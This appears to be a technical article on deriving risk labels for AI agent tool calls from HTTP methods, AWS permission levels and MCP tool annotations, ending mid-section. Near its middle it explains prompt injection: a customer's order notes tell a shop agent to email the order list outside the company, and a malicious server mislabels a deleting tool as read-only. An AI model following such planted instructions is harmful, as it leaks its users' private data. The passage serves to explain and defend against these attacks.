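# Using HTTP methods and cloud permission levels as risk labels for AI agent actions

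## What do HTTP methods and cloud access levels say about an action?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, often several in a row. A tool call is one request by the agent to run a named tool with particular arguments. Many tools simply pass requests to web and cloud services, so a tool call usually sends a request to a server. Some of these requests only fetch information, while others delete files, send messages or change who can get into an account. A risk label records how consequential an action is. Developers use these labels to train models or to decide when an agent should stop and ask a person.

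Labelling by hand is slow, because a single cloud storage service can offer well over a hundred operations. The request methods of HTTP, the protocol of the web, and the access levels that cloud providers attach to permissions already sort these operations, and both conventions predate language-model agents. An inherited label is one computed from either convention without anyone judging the consequences of the action. How far to trust it depends a good deal on what its designers intended the convention for.

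### A clean-up task, call by call

Suppose a company asks an agent to find unused storage in its Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, delete it, and report the deletions as an issue on GitHub, where the company tracks its software work. The storage is in Amazon S3, which keeps files ("objects") in containers ("buckets"). A plausible run looks like this, with the main permission for each call and its level taken from AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3*:

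| Step | Operation | HTTP method | Cloud permission | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See which buckets exist | ListBuckets | GET | s3:ListAllMyBuckets | List |
| Look for an owner's name in a bucket's tags | GetBucketTagging | GET | s3:GetBucketTagging | Read |
| Open a file to find out what it is | GetObject | GET | s3:GetObject | Read |
| Tag the bucket as due for deletion | PutBucketTagging | PUT | s3:PutBucketTagging | Tagging, Write |
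| Delete the files in bulk | DeleteObjects | POST | s3:DeleteObject | Write |
| Delete the empty bucket | DeleteBucket | DELETE | s3:DeleteBucket | Write |
| Report the deletions | Create an issue (GitHub) | POST | none at AWS | none |

Someone who builds training data from thousands of such runs wants the model to make the first three calls without asking permission and to pause before the fifth. That takes a label on each call, because one label on the whole task ("storage clean-up: risky") would teach the model to ask permission before it has even looked. Labels can be wrong in two ways. A false-safe label marks a consequential action as harmless, and a model trained on it may delete things without asking. A false-alarm label marks a harmless action as consequential, and a model trained on it asks permission so often that the user stops reading the prompts.

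Neither HTTP methods nor AWS permissions alone cover every call in this run. The bulk deletion is sent as a POST, as the request syntax in AWS's *DeleteObjects* shows, so a script that only checked for the DELETE method would miss the most destructive call in the table. AWS permissions do not apply to GitHub. The low-level interface of DynamoDB, a database service, accepts its requests as POST, including reads such as AWS's GetItem example, so only the permission distinguishes looking up a record from deleting it.

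### The parts of an HTTP request

An HTTP request starts with a method and a target, such as `GET /repos/{owner}/{repo}/issues`. Header fields come next, with information such as credentials and the data format. Some requests also carry content, such as a filled-in form or a file. The server responds with a status code and usually some content.

An endpoint is a single operation of a web interface, identified by its method and path together. At GitHub, the path above belongs to two endpoints, a GET that lists a software project's issues and a POST that creates a new one. GitHub says it uses an appropriate method for each action "where possible", with GET to retrieve, POST to create, PATCH to update properties, PUT to replace and DELETE to delete.

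The HTTP method is an attractive source of risk labels because it comes from a short list and should mean the same thing on every server. A program can read the method from a request without knowing anything about the service, and some software already computes risk labels this way.

### "Safe" and "idempotent"

RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics*, an internet standard announced in June 2022, defines the meanings of HTTP methods for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) (RFC Editor, 2022). Section 9.2 defines two properties of methods.

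The HTTP standard calls a method safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client (the program that sends the request) "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server.

The next paragraph of RFC 9110 matters more for a risk label, because it explains that the definition does not prevent a server from doing something harmful, or something that is not read-only, when it receives a safe request. The request still counts as safe because the client did not ask for the extra behaviour and "cannot be held accountable for it". RFC 9110 gives the example that most servers log every request, which could in principle fill the disk and crash the machine. Its other example is a click on a web advertisement, which is a safe request that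 often charges the advertiser's account.

Fielding (2002) had made the point more bluntly twenty years earlier, in a message to a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list. He explained that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe, but not its results. He blamed whoever implemented the server for any loss of property, including money, that a GET causes. W3C takes the same position on blame in *Safe interactions*. Retrieving a page creates no obligation for whoever retrieves it, and it is wrong to publish a link that charges a credit card when followed.

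The definition of "safe" is therefore essentially a rule about responsibility. This helps the operator of a search engine, who can cite the standard if a crawler follows a link and a page disappears. It is less useful to the person whose agent followed the link, because the page is gone regardless of who was at fault. A risk label has to predict what will happen, but the method only indicates what the client meant to request.

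The second property is idempotence, which means that sending the same request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. All safe methods are idempotent, and so are PUT and DELETE. The definition again covers only the intended effect, so a server may still log each request separately or keep a history of revisions.

To define both properties, let *s* be the server's state as the interface presents it, and let *f* be the change the client intends.

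- Safe: *f*(*s*) = *s* for every *s*.
- Idempotent: *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every *s*.

Every safe request is therefore idempotent. An idempotent request can still do damage. Deleting a bucket twice leaves things as they were after deleting it once, which may be very harmful. If an idempotent request changes anything, then *s* and *f*(*s*) are two different states that both lead to *f*(*s*), and nobody can tell from the result alone which of the two came before. Undoing a PUT or a DELETE that changed something therefore always takes a record from somewhere else, such as a backup or a stored older version. The label "idempotent" gives no assurance about an action's reversibility (whether, at what cost and for how long someone can undo its effects).

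### The methods an agent is likely to use

| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | A current copy of the resource | yes | yes |
| HEAD | The same as GET, without the content | yes | yes |
| OPTIONS | A description of how to communicate with the resource | yes | yes |
| QUERY | The result of a query carried in the request's content | yes | yes |
| POST | Processing of the content in whatever way the resource defines | no | no |
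| PUT | Replacement of the resource's state, or its creation | no | yes |
| PATCH | A partial change to the resource | no | no |
| DELETE | Removal of the resource from its address | no | yes |

IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list, gives a yes or no for whether each registered method is safe and whether it is idempotent, so a program can look these up. But "no" means only that the standard does not guarantee the property. MDN's *Idempotent*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, describes POST and PATCH as "not guaranteed to be idempotent". A particular POST may well be idempotent. It may also only read data, as with DynamoDB, in which case a labelling script that treats "no" under "Safe" as proof of danger will raise a false alarm.

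QUERY exists because of that confusion. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) explains that searches through a web interface ordinarily put the search terms in the address of a GET request. Addresses have length limits that the client often cannot know beforehand, are awkward for some kinds of data, and are more likely to be logged than the request's content. Many developers therefore send searches as POST requests, with the terms in the content, but then nobody can tell that the request is only a search without specific knowledge of the server. QUERY also takes its input in the content, but it is explicitly safe and idempotent. The paper's comparison of the methods lists POST as "potentially no" for both properties.

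The document history in IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026) gives 15 June 2026 as the publication date of the specification, RFC 10008. It is a Proposed Standard, the first of two levels on the IETF's standards track. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) calls QUERY the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010. The effect on labelling is modest so far. When a service moves its searches from POST to QUERY, those searches stop causing false alarms, but a script whose method table predates June 2026 has no row for QUERY and will treat it however the script's author chose to treat unknown methods.

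### What the method properties are for

RFC 9110 distinguishes safe from unsafe methods so that crawlers can follow links and browsers can fetch pages ahead of time without fear of causing harm. It identifies idempotent methods so that a client can resend a request if the connection breaks before an answer arrives. The client should not automatically resend any other kind of request unless it has some way to know that doing so is acceptable. Caching draws on the same ideas. A cache may answer a second GET from a stored copy, but not a second POST, because that POST might be an instruction to do something.

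A machine makes all of these decisions in bulk about servers it knows nothing about, and a rough sorting is good enough. Even crawlers now go beyond the safe methods. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, Google's crawlers send POST requests as well as GET, and a small number of PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests that scripts on the visited pages trigger.

The HTTP standard recommends that a program acting for a user distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it presents possible actions, so that the user can learn of an unsafe action before the program requests it. This is close to what agent developers want. The standard also mentions constraining the automated use of unsafe methods when the program is processing content it cannot trust. Using the method to decide when an agent should ask a person is therefore a fair extension of the standard, but using it to grade how dangerous the action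 is goes beyond the text.

### Cloud permissions and the five AWS access levels

A cloud permission is a named right to perform one kind of operation in a cloud account. In s3:GetObject, for example, s3 is the service and GetObject is the action. Administrators group permissions into policies and attach those policies to people or programs. The provider refuses any request the policies do not cover.

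According to AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations*, some operations need more than one permission, and some permissions apply to many operations. Copying an object requires s3:GetObject (a Read permission) for the source and s3:PutObject (a Write permission) for the destination, so anyone who labels calls rather than permissions needs a rule for combining levels. Removing a bucket's automatic expiry rules (DeleteBucketLifecycle) requires a permission with "Put" in its name.

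AWS sorts permissions into five access levels, which it also publishes in a form that programs can read. The definitions are in AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries*:

| Access level | What the permission allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Finding out which resources exist, without seeing their contents | s3:ListBucket |
| Read | Reading the contents and attributes of resources, without editing them | s3:GetObject |
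| Write | Creating, deleting or modifying resources | s3:DeleteBucket |
| Permissions management | Controlling who has access within AWS services | s3:PutBucketPolicy |
| Tagging | Changing only the tags on a resource | iam:TagRole |

The word "only" in the last row is strict. Creating a role (an identity that programs can take on) may include tagging it, but AWS puts CreateRole under Write because the action does more than tag. In the S3 reference, AWS gives some permissions two levels: s3:PutBucketPolicy is both Permissions management and Write, and s3:PutBucketTagging is both Tagging and Write. Code that expects one level per permission will fail on these or keep the first level it finds without reporting an error.

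AWS made the levels for policy summaries, which condense what can be a long list of permissions for a human reviewer. For a policy on EC2, the virtual-server service, the summary might read "Full: List, Read" and "Limited: Write", which means that the policy grants all of the service's List and Read actions and some of its Write actions. The reviewer wants to know what kind of power the holder would have, possibly months before anyone uses it. In its guide to the permission tables, AWS says that the classification helps a reader understand the level of access that an action grants in a policy.

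### Five things a risk label may need to express

"Risk" covers several different worries, and the clean-up task raises all of them. The label may need to show whether a call changes any state, as deleting a bucket does but reading a tag does not. It may also need to show whether anyone can undo the change and, separately, how bad the change would be, since a lost scratch file and a lost set of accounts can be equally permanent. Calls can also disclose information. Opening a file may bring a password into the agent's working text, and an issue on a public project may reveal the names of internal systems. Finally, calls can cost money or use computing time, whether or not they change anything the user cares about.

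| What the label may need to express | Did the designers of HTTP methods mean to express it? | Did AWS mean its access levels to express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether state changes | Yes, as what the client asks for | Yes, as what the holder may do |
| Whether someone can undo the change | No | No |
| How bad the change would be | Barely: safe methods should do no harm, with no grades among the rest | Barely: Permissions management is a class of its own |
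| Whether the call discloses information | No | In part, through the line between List and Read |
| What the call costs | Barely: safe methods should cause no loss of property or unusual burden | No |

Only the first row has a clear yes for both HTTP methods and cloud access levels. The Write level doesn't show whether an action is reversible, since it includes both s3:CreateBucket and s3:DeleteBucket, and a new bucket is easy to remove while a deleted one may not be recoverable. HTTP has a separate method for deletion, but RFC 9110 explicitly leaves open whether the server destroys the underlying data or keeps it.

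The partial entries do carry some useful information about risk. AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor policies that include Permissions management, which implies that it considers such permissions more serious than most. Its List and Read levels separate knowing that a file exists from seeing what is in it. HTTP has a rough counterpart in HEAD, which fetches information about a resource without its content. But RFC 9110 gives efficiency as the usual reason for sending a HEAD, without mentioning confidentiality, and a GET can do either job. In the clean-up task, the agent uses GET both to list the buckets and to open a file. The AWS distinction is coarse too. Read covers both a public logo and a file of customer passwords, and it concerns only what the holder can learn, not whether the agent then passes the information on to somebody else. The agent does pass information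 on in the reporting step, where it creates a GitHub issue using POST, the same method that a harmless search might use. According to GitHub's description of the endpoint, reproduced in AprovanLabs' *Create an issue*, creating an issue triggers notifications, so other people may have read the report before anyone thinks of withdrawing it.

Both conventions also classify an action by its kind, regardless of its arguments. A DeleteObjects call that lists last year's temporary files uses the same method and needs the same permission as one that lists the only backup of a customer database, so both calls inherit the same label. To tell them apart, someone has to check the object names in the request and probably the contents of the bucket.

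## How does software turn an HTTP method into a risk label?

An OpenAPI description is a machine-readable file that lists a web interface's endpoints, with the method and parameters of each. Many companies already publish one for the programmers who use their service, and a program can label every endpoint in it by method alone. Here is a shortened description of an imaginary shop's interface:

```yaml
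paths:
  /orders:
    get:
      operationId: listOrders
    post:
      operationId: createOrder
  /orders/search:
    post:
      operationId: searchOrders
  /orders/{id}:
    delete:
      operationId: deleteOrder
```

To derive risk labels from this file, a program does the following:

1. Read the description and list every combination of path and method.
2. Look up the method in a table, for example "GET: harmless, anything else: consequential".
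3. Attach the result to the operation as its label.
4. If the developer has written a different label for that operation, use the developer's label instead.

With that table, the first three steps label listing orders as harmless and the other three operations as consequential. The label on the search is a false alarm, because searching only reads data. Changing the table can't correct this without mislabeling order creation, which does change data. Searching for an order and creating one use the same method, and the lookup uses only the method, so only step 4 can distinguish them.

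### The "always allow" button

OpenAI built this procedure into GPT Actions, which let custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular purpose) call outside services. Whoever builds the GPT supplies an OpenAPI description. The format has room for extra fields with names that start with "x-", and OpenAI defined one called `x-openai-isConsequential`. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives its effects:

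| Value of the field | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| true | Asks the user to confirm every time, with no "always allow" button |
| false | Shows the "always allow" button |
| absent | Treats a GET operation as false and every other operation as true |

The label therefore controls whether the user can tell ChatGPT to stop asking. In the shop, a user could click "always allow" the first time the agent lists orders and never see that prompt again, but every search would bring up a new prompt. This design reduces the harm from a false-safe label a little, since the prompts don't stop until the user clicks the button. But the click approves all later calls to the same operation, and their arguments may be quite different.

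OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. Its default is much broader and treats every POST request as consequential.

Microsoft adopted the field for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, and kept "openai" in the name. Copilot normally shows the user what it is about to send to a plugin and asks for permission. By default, it offers "always allow" for GET operations but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE. Developers can override this default with the field. In Microsoft's examples, setting it to false on `POST /reminders` lets users stop the prompts when Copilot creates reminders, and setting it to true on `GET /reminders` makes Copilot ask every time it reads them.

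Microsoft also advises developers to set the value to true for any action with side effects in the external system. Creating a reminder is a side effect, so the first example contradicts this advice, though its setting is probably sensible because an unwanted reminder does little harm. As a result, "consequential" means "changes something" in the advice but "changes something that matters" in the example, and anyone who collects these values as training labels will get a mixture of the two.

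Atlassian, which makes Jira and Confluence, has a similar rule for its Rovo agents. According to Atlassian's *Action*, a developer who adds an action must choose the verb that describes it best: GET, CREATE, UPDATE, DELETE or TRIGGER. An agent started by an automation rule will run only GET actions. In *What's the impact of actionVerb in Rovo action?*, a post on Atlassian's developer forum, ppasler noticed that GET actions need no confirmation in chat. A reply confirmed that the platform treats the other four verbs alike, as "not GET".

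Rovo does not compute the verb from the request, so the shop's developer could correctly label the POST search as GET. A developer could also wrongly label an action that changes data as GET. In *Rovo agent doesn't want to invoke CREATE action*, VladimirNegacevschi described an action that would not run under the verb CREATE. Someone on the forum suggested GET as a debugging step, and the action then ran, although VladimirNegacevschi still thought CREATE was more appropriate. A developer who leaves such a workaround in place has a false-safe label, not from misunderstanding the action but because it would not run under the accurate label.

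Atlassian may soon remove part of that incentive by relaxing the GET-only limit in automations. In the discussion of *RFC-134* (2026), its plan to offer the same actions to outside AI applications, the company wrote that it was working on this change. The limit was still in its reference documentation in August 2026.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs across all ChatGPT plans. By August 2026 people with personal accounts could no longer create them, according to a help article quoted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* gives the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces as 11 December 2026, and 11 February 2027 for workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme. OpenAI is moving users to plugins, but custom actions do not transfer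 automatically, so developers have to set up and test a replacement. The field will remain in use after custom GPTs are retired because Microsoft's Copilot also reads it.

### Four hints for MCP tools

`x-openai-isConsequential` has two values. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a richer vocabulary. In MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and the application that runs the agent, called the client, calls them. A tool annotation is an optional field in which the tool's author describes how the tool behaves. In a blog post of March 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explain the four yes-or-no hints that the standard has had since its revision of 26 March 2025:

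| Hint | What "true" means | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | true | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Calling the tool again with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
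| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, not a closed domain | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations writes data, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside its own environment. If a server provides no annotations, clients that follow these defaults will wrongly flag every read as risky, even a read of the shop's order list. The maintainers note that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

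"Destructive" has a narrower meaning in MCP than in ordinary speech. Its opposite is "additive", so a tool that only creates new records is not destructive, even if nobody can take back what it created. The destructiveHint label has no meaning when readOnlyHint is true, but not every client applies that rule. Apollo GraphQL, which makes an MCP server for a different kind of web interface, used to omit destructiveHint on its read-only tools. It now sets the hint to false because OpenAI's software appeared to apply the default of true even to those tools.

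### Three generators, three tables

According to Lane's *The MCP Layer Is Being Built Outside The Contract* (2026), developers generate MCP servers from OpenAPI descriptions and almost never write them by hand. Lane counts at least seven vendors with a product for this. OpenAPI has no standard field for whether an operation is destructive, so the generators infer it from the HTTP method.

Tools differ in what they infer from an HTTP method. The table compares two open-source generators, rmcp-openapi and emcee, with the mapping published by Faucet, a program that builds a web interface and MCP tools from a database.

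| Method | rmcp-openapi | emcee | Faucet, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | read-only, idempotent | read-only, idempotent | read-only, idempotent |
| POST | writes, not destructive, not idempotent | writes, destructive, not idempotent | writes, not destructive, not idempotent |
| PUT | writes, destructive, idempotent | writes, destructive, idempotent | writes, destructive, idempotent |
| PATCH | writes, destructive, not idempotent | writes, destructive, not idempotent | writes, destructive, idempotent |
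| DELETE | writes, destructive, idempotent | writes, destructive, idempotent | writes, destructive, not idempotent |

The rmcp-openapi column is the easiest to confirm. The project's *Add support for standard MCP tool annotations* contains the table, a reason for each row and the code. The developers then implemented and tested the mapping, according to the merge request, and the documentation for version 0.25.1 still describes hints generated from the method.

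The POST row sets destructiveHint: false on the grounds that POST creates resources and so does not destroy existing data. HTTP does not guarantee this. The bulk deletion in the storage clean-up task was a POST, so this rule would wrongly label the most destructive call of the run as safe.

emcee makes the opposite choice. mattt (2025), in *Add tool annotations*, added the hints on 14 August 2025 and described them as following the usual conventions for HTTP methods. They are on by default. emcee would label the bulk deletion correctly, but it also calls an ordinary "create" operation destructive, which MCP's definition does not support. As a guess about a POST that nobody has examined, emcee's value seems the better one, since it matches MCP's own default for tools whose behaviour is unknown.

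Faucet's blog post *MCP Tool Annotations Are the Seatbelt Your Database Queries Needed* has the other two differences. It marks DELETE as not idempotent, although the HTTP standard says it is, and gives no reason. The practical effect is small, since a client that follows the hint just won't retry automatically if the connection breaks during a deletion. The post also marks PATCH as idempotent, which HTTP does not guarantee. This may be true of Faucet's own updates, which set columns to given values, but it would be a risky rule for other services. For example, a PATCH that adds ten to a stock count adds twenty if the client sends it twice.

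Faucet's blog post and manual describe different sets of tools. The blog post shows separate tools for each database table, such as `delete_customer`, with all four hints. The manual, *MCP Server*, lists eight fixed tools for all tables and mentions only readOnlyHint. The project's February 2026 overview (Faucet, 2026) lists the same eight. The Faucet column is therefore best read as a published rule that the software may or may not follow.

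The manual lists one of the eight tools as read-only, but that tool runs whatever database command the agent writes, and its description doesn't limit it to commands that read data. The manual does mention an error for "read-only violations", so the server may block commands that change data. If the server allows deletions, a tool that can destroy data is wrongly labeled read-only.

The generators also differ on openWorldHint. rmcp-openapi and emcee set it to true for every tool, in rmcp-openapi's case because all these tools call external services. Faucet's examples set it to false. The MCP maintainers consider this the hint most sensitive to where the server runs, since "external" could mean outside the machine or outside the company network. Each of the three generators uses the same value throughout, so the hint can't help a client distinguish between tools from the same generator.

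Fixed tables can also lack entries for new methods, such as QUERY, the new HTTP method for searches. rmcp-openapi attaches no annotations for a method it does not recognise, so a client that follows MCP's defaults would treat a QUERY search as a possibly destructive write. The same generator labels a search sent with POST, the method QUERY replaced, "not destructive". emcee's code handles only the five methods in the table above and makes no tool from a QUERY endpoint.

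### The shop's four endpoints under each rule

For Rovo, the table assumes that the developer chooses the most fitting verb. Faucet builds its own interface and does not read other companies' descriptions, so its row applies the published mapping.

| Rule | List orders (GET) | Search orders (POST) | Create order (POST) | Delete order (DELETE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Actions and Copilot | user can choose "always allow" | asks every time | asks every time | asks every time |
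| Rovo | no confirmation | no confirmation | asks | asks |
| rmcp-openapi | read-only, idempotent | writes, not destructive, not idempotent | writes, not destructive, not idempotent | writes, destructive, idempotent |
| emcee | read-only, idempotent | writes, destructive, not idempotent | writes, destructive, not idempotent | writes, destructive, idempotent |
| Faucet's mapping | read-only, idempotent | writes, not destructive, not idempotent | writes, not destructive, not idempotent | writes, destructive, not idempotent |
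| MCP defaults, no annotations | writes, destructive, not idempotent | writes, destructive, not idempotent | writes, destructive, not idempotent | writes, destructive, not idempotent |

Only Rovo labels the search correctly, because a person chose the verb. Every rule that relies on the HTTP method must give the search and the new order the same label, because both requests use the same method.

The disagreement over POST affects some clients more than others. A client that asks the user before running any tool not labeled read-only behaves the same way with all three generators. It asks before the search, the new order and the deletion, and only the search prompt is unnecessary. A client that asks only before tools labeled destructive, to spare its users some prompts, places the order without asking if it relies on rmcp-openapi's labels. With emcee's labels, it asks before the order but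 also before every search.

If creating an order charges a card, most users would want that prompt. But rmcp-openapi's label is correct by MCP's definition, because creating an order adds something and destroys nothing. The client in this example wrongly uses destructiveHint as a general measure of risk. Anyone building training data from MCP tools should also check which table produced each "destructive" label before merging labels from several generators. A dataset that mixes rmcp-openapi and emcee could list the same POST endpoint once as destructive and once as not.

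### Overrides, and how rarely they appear

The shop's developer can fix the search's risk label in Copilot by adding one line, `x-openai-isConsequential: false`, under `searchOrders`. That line has no effect in rmcp-openapi or emcee, because both compute the hints from the method and skip step 4 of the procedure. emcee has a `--no-annotations` option, but it switches off the hints for all tools.

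Zilla, a gateway that can present an existing web interface as MCP tools, lets people override the hint it would choose from the HTTP method. According to Aklivity's *OpenAPI Specs as Tools*, Zilla first uses the settings of whoever runs the gateway, then any hint that the interface's developer has written in a field called `x-zilla-mcp`, and uses the HTTP method only if both are missing. This order is sensible for risk labels because the method decides only when nobody has looked at the operation.

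Published API descriptions rarely seem to include extra fields for turning an interface into tools for agents. Lane searched 17,615 OpenAPI documents from 7,213 providers and found such fields at ten providers, or 0.14%. The ten providers used thirteen different fields. Four of these mean "make this operation a tool", and most of the others deal with naming, descriptions or which data to include. `x-openai-isConsequential` is not on Lane's list.

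The true number of overrides is higher, because developers often add them while generating the server, without publishing the result. Lane found 34 Speakeasy fields in the collection, but not the one that Speakeasy, one of the vendors, designed for MCP tools. Speakeasy's instructions have developers apply that field through a separate file at build time, so it never reaches the published description. These corrections help the developer's own users, but someone who downloads public descriptions to label calls in bulk sees only the uncorrected methods.

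Lane would like OpenAPI to add a standard field for destructive operations. Often only the provider knows whether an operation is destructive. It may know, for instance, that its DELETE keeps the data for thirty days. When someone proposed such metadata, OpenAPI's maintainers suggested trying it as an extension first, since agents do not yet share a standard for it. Lane thought this was reasonable in March 2026 but has found it less so each month since, because vendors have been giving the same field name, `x-mcp`, different meanings.

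StackOne, which sells connections between agents and business software, uses its own labeling scheme rather than waiting for a standard. *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) explains that each StackOne action has a declared type (read, write, delete, search or execute), from which the company computes readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint. Such a scheme would give the shop's search and its new order different labels even though both are POSTs. However, somebody has to classify every action first, which is the work that inherited labels were meant to avoid.

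### What hints can and cannot do

MCP's designers debated the hints from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered during the original review how a client could use a hint it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it, based on the information it has about the server.

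The official programming libraries include the same warning. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, from the C# library, says that clients should never make decisions about tool use based on annotations from untrusted servers. A malicious server can declare a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. In practice, according to the maintainers' March 2026 post, most clients treat any server the user has installed as trusted and make no further distinction.

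A trusted server's labels can also be wrong. If the shop runs its own server and generates the hints with rmcp-openapi, the search is still labelled as a write, because the generator's table for turning methods into hints is crude. The rule about untrusted servers protects a client from deception, but not from this kind of error.

The maintainers still see good uses for hints. The most common is deciding when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically but ask before running a destructive one. A company could also combine hints with other evidence in a system of rules, such as "no destructive tools without approval", so that one wrong hint does less damage. Hints could also help users understand what a tool does before it runs, but the maintainers found no client that let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in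 its approval prompts. The closest thing they found in production was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of users switch on.

They also say that hints enforce nothing. To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, a company should use network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the tool can reach. Hints don't help the model resist prompt injection either, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

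Prompt injection also shows why correct labels on individual tools may not be enough. The maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Suppose the shop's agent can also send email, and a customer uses an order's delivery notes to tell it to email the whole order list to a certain address. Listing orders is correctly labelled read-only, so a client may allow it without asking. Sending email is correctly labelled non-destructive, because it only adds a message. If the agent follows the customer's instructions, the order list still leaves the company.

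When the maintainers wrote their post, there were five open proposals for further annotations, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. The maintainers suggest judging each proposal partly by whether it helps a client assess combinations of tools and whether any client would behave differently because of it.

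## When does a GET request change something or give something away?

OpenAI, Microsoft and the makers of MCP generators disagree about how to treat POST requests, but they all treat GET requests as safe. If a GET request changes something or gives something away, that label is wrong, and the agent may send the request without anyone seeing it first.

A GET can have four kinds of effect beyond returning data:

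| Kind of effect | Example | Does the server misuse GET? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | The server adds a line to its log | No |
| Deliberate but misfiled | Opening a link approves an expense claim | Yes |
| Chargeable | A data service bills for each lookup | Usually not, if the customer agreed to the price |
| Disclosing | The address contains a customer's name and goes to an outside company | No |

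Incidental effects are so common that anyone labeling requests has to ignore most of them. For *Deemon* (2017), Pellegrino and colleagues monitored web applications from the inside while testing them, and found that almost all operations changed some stored state. Far fewer mattered for security. In AbanteCart, only 8 of the 335 state-changing operations did, although in Simple Invoices all of them did. A program that compared the database before and after each call would therefore label nearly everything consequential, so somebody still has to decide which changes count.

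### The Google Web Accelerator

The classic case of GET being used for actions it shouldn't be dates from May 2005, when Google released a test version of Web Accelerator. The program sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on the links. It did this on any page the user had open, including pages that required a login, except encrypted (HTTPS) pages.

Within two days, the software company 37signals had traced a series of deletions to Google's accelerator, according to *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005). A few users of the company's web applications Basecamp and Backpack had complained about deleted accounts. In *Google Web Accelerator*, a warning to other developers, 37signals president Jason Fried (2005) described Backpack pages "disappearing" because the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on the page, including "delete this".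 Asking "are you sure?" didn't help, because that question was a script that ran when somebody clicked the link, and the accelerator requested the address without clicking.

The evidence comes from a handful of users. One developer who commented on Fried's post had tried the accelerator on pages with delete links and lost nothing. Another thought users might be deleting each other's data by hand, because Google had confirmed that the accelerator was showing some people stored pages with other users' names on them. But 37signals had investigated its own servers, and other people described similar problems. According to Hicks, the programmer Mike Rumble could not stay signed in to his email and blamed the accelerator for following the sign-out link.

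Google had tried to avoid this. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, because links that perform a function, such as a deletion, would typically have one. She conceded that this assumption might be wrong. Bicking, a programmer, later called a version that skipped such links somewhat improved, but was unsure whether that would be enough. A question mark is also a poor sign of danger because the addresses of ordinary searches contain one too.

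Fried admitted that deletions should technically have been buttons rather than links. Other developers defended the links. Under the HTTP standard of the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, and Willison pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (2005) that this phrase in internet standards allows exceptions for valid reasons. David Heinemeier Hansson, commenting on Fried's post, argued that many developers had considered a login such a reason because search engines' crawlers could not get past one.

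Hansson's argument is a weak excuse, but it explains why these links had survived. If a GET link on a public page deletes things, a crawler soon follows it, and the developer learns not to do it again. Links behind a login had not been tested this way until the accelerator followed them with the user's own access. Agents usually have the user's access too, often in internal tools that no crawler has visited, so years of safe crawling on the public web are little evidence that an agent's GETs will be safe.

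Another comment on Fried's post shows how hard it can be to separate incidental effects from misfiled ones. A developer called JohnO had built systems in which opening a record to edit it locked it for everyone else. One such GET is normal use, but an agent that opens every record this way to look for a phone number could lock the whole office out of them all.

### Unsubscribing with one click

Mailing-list emails can include an unsubscribe address in their header, and anti-spam software often fetches every address there to check for malicious content. *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017), an explanation from the email-industry body CSA, warns that these fetches can unsubscribe people by accident. The sender's server can't automatically tell a scanner from a person, so many senders made the address open a page with a confirmation step that a scanner would not complete.

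That solution fails when there is nobody to confirm. For example, a mail provider may want to unsubscribe a user who has just reported a message as junk, or a mailbox that its owner has abandoned. Levine and Herkula (2017), in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (RFC 8058), moved the action to POST. The sender adds a second header field showing that it supports one-click unsubscribing. The mail program can then send a POST to the same address, with `List-Unsubscribe=One-Click` as its content, and the server removes the person from the list at once. A GET to that address can still open the confirmation page. Mail programs must not send the POST without the user's consent.

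A label based on the method is right for these addresses, since GET shows a page and POST acts. But senders had to change their servers to make this true, and nothing obliges the developers of other email links to do the same. Suppose an expense system emails a manager a link that approves a claim as soon as somebody opens it. An agent summarizing the manager's inbox might open the link to find out what the claim is for and unintentionally approve it.

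Levine and Herkula also say that senders must not answer the POST with a redirect to another address, partly because many browsers have turned redirected POSTs into GETs. This complicates labeling calls from a log, because the method a client first sends is not always the one that reaches the final server.

### What happens when a POST becomes a GET?

Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, measured how often websites accept a GET in place of a POST. They tested the 10,000 most popular sites on Tranco, a public ranking, without logging in.

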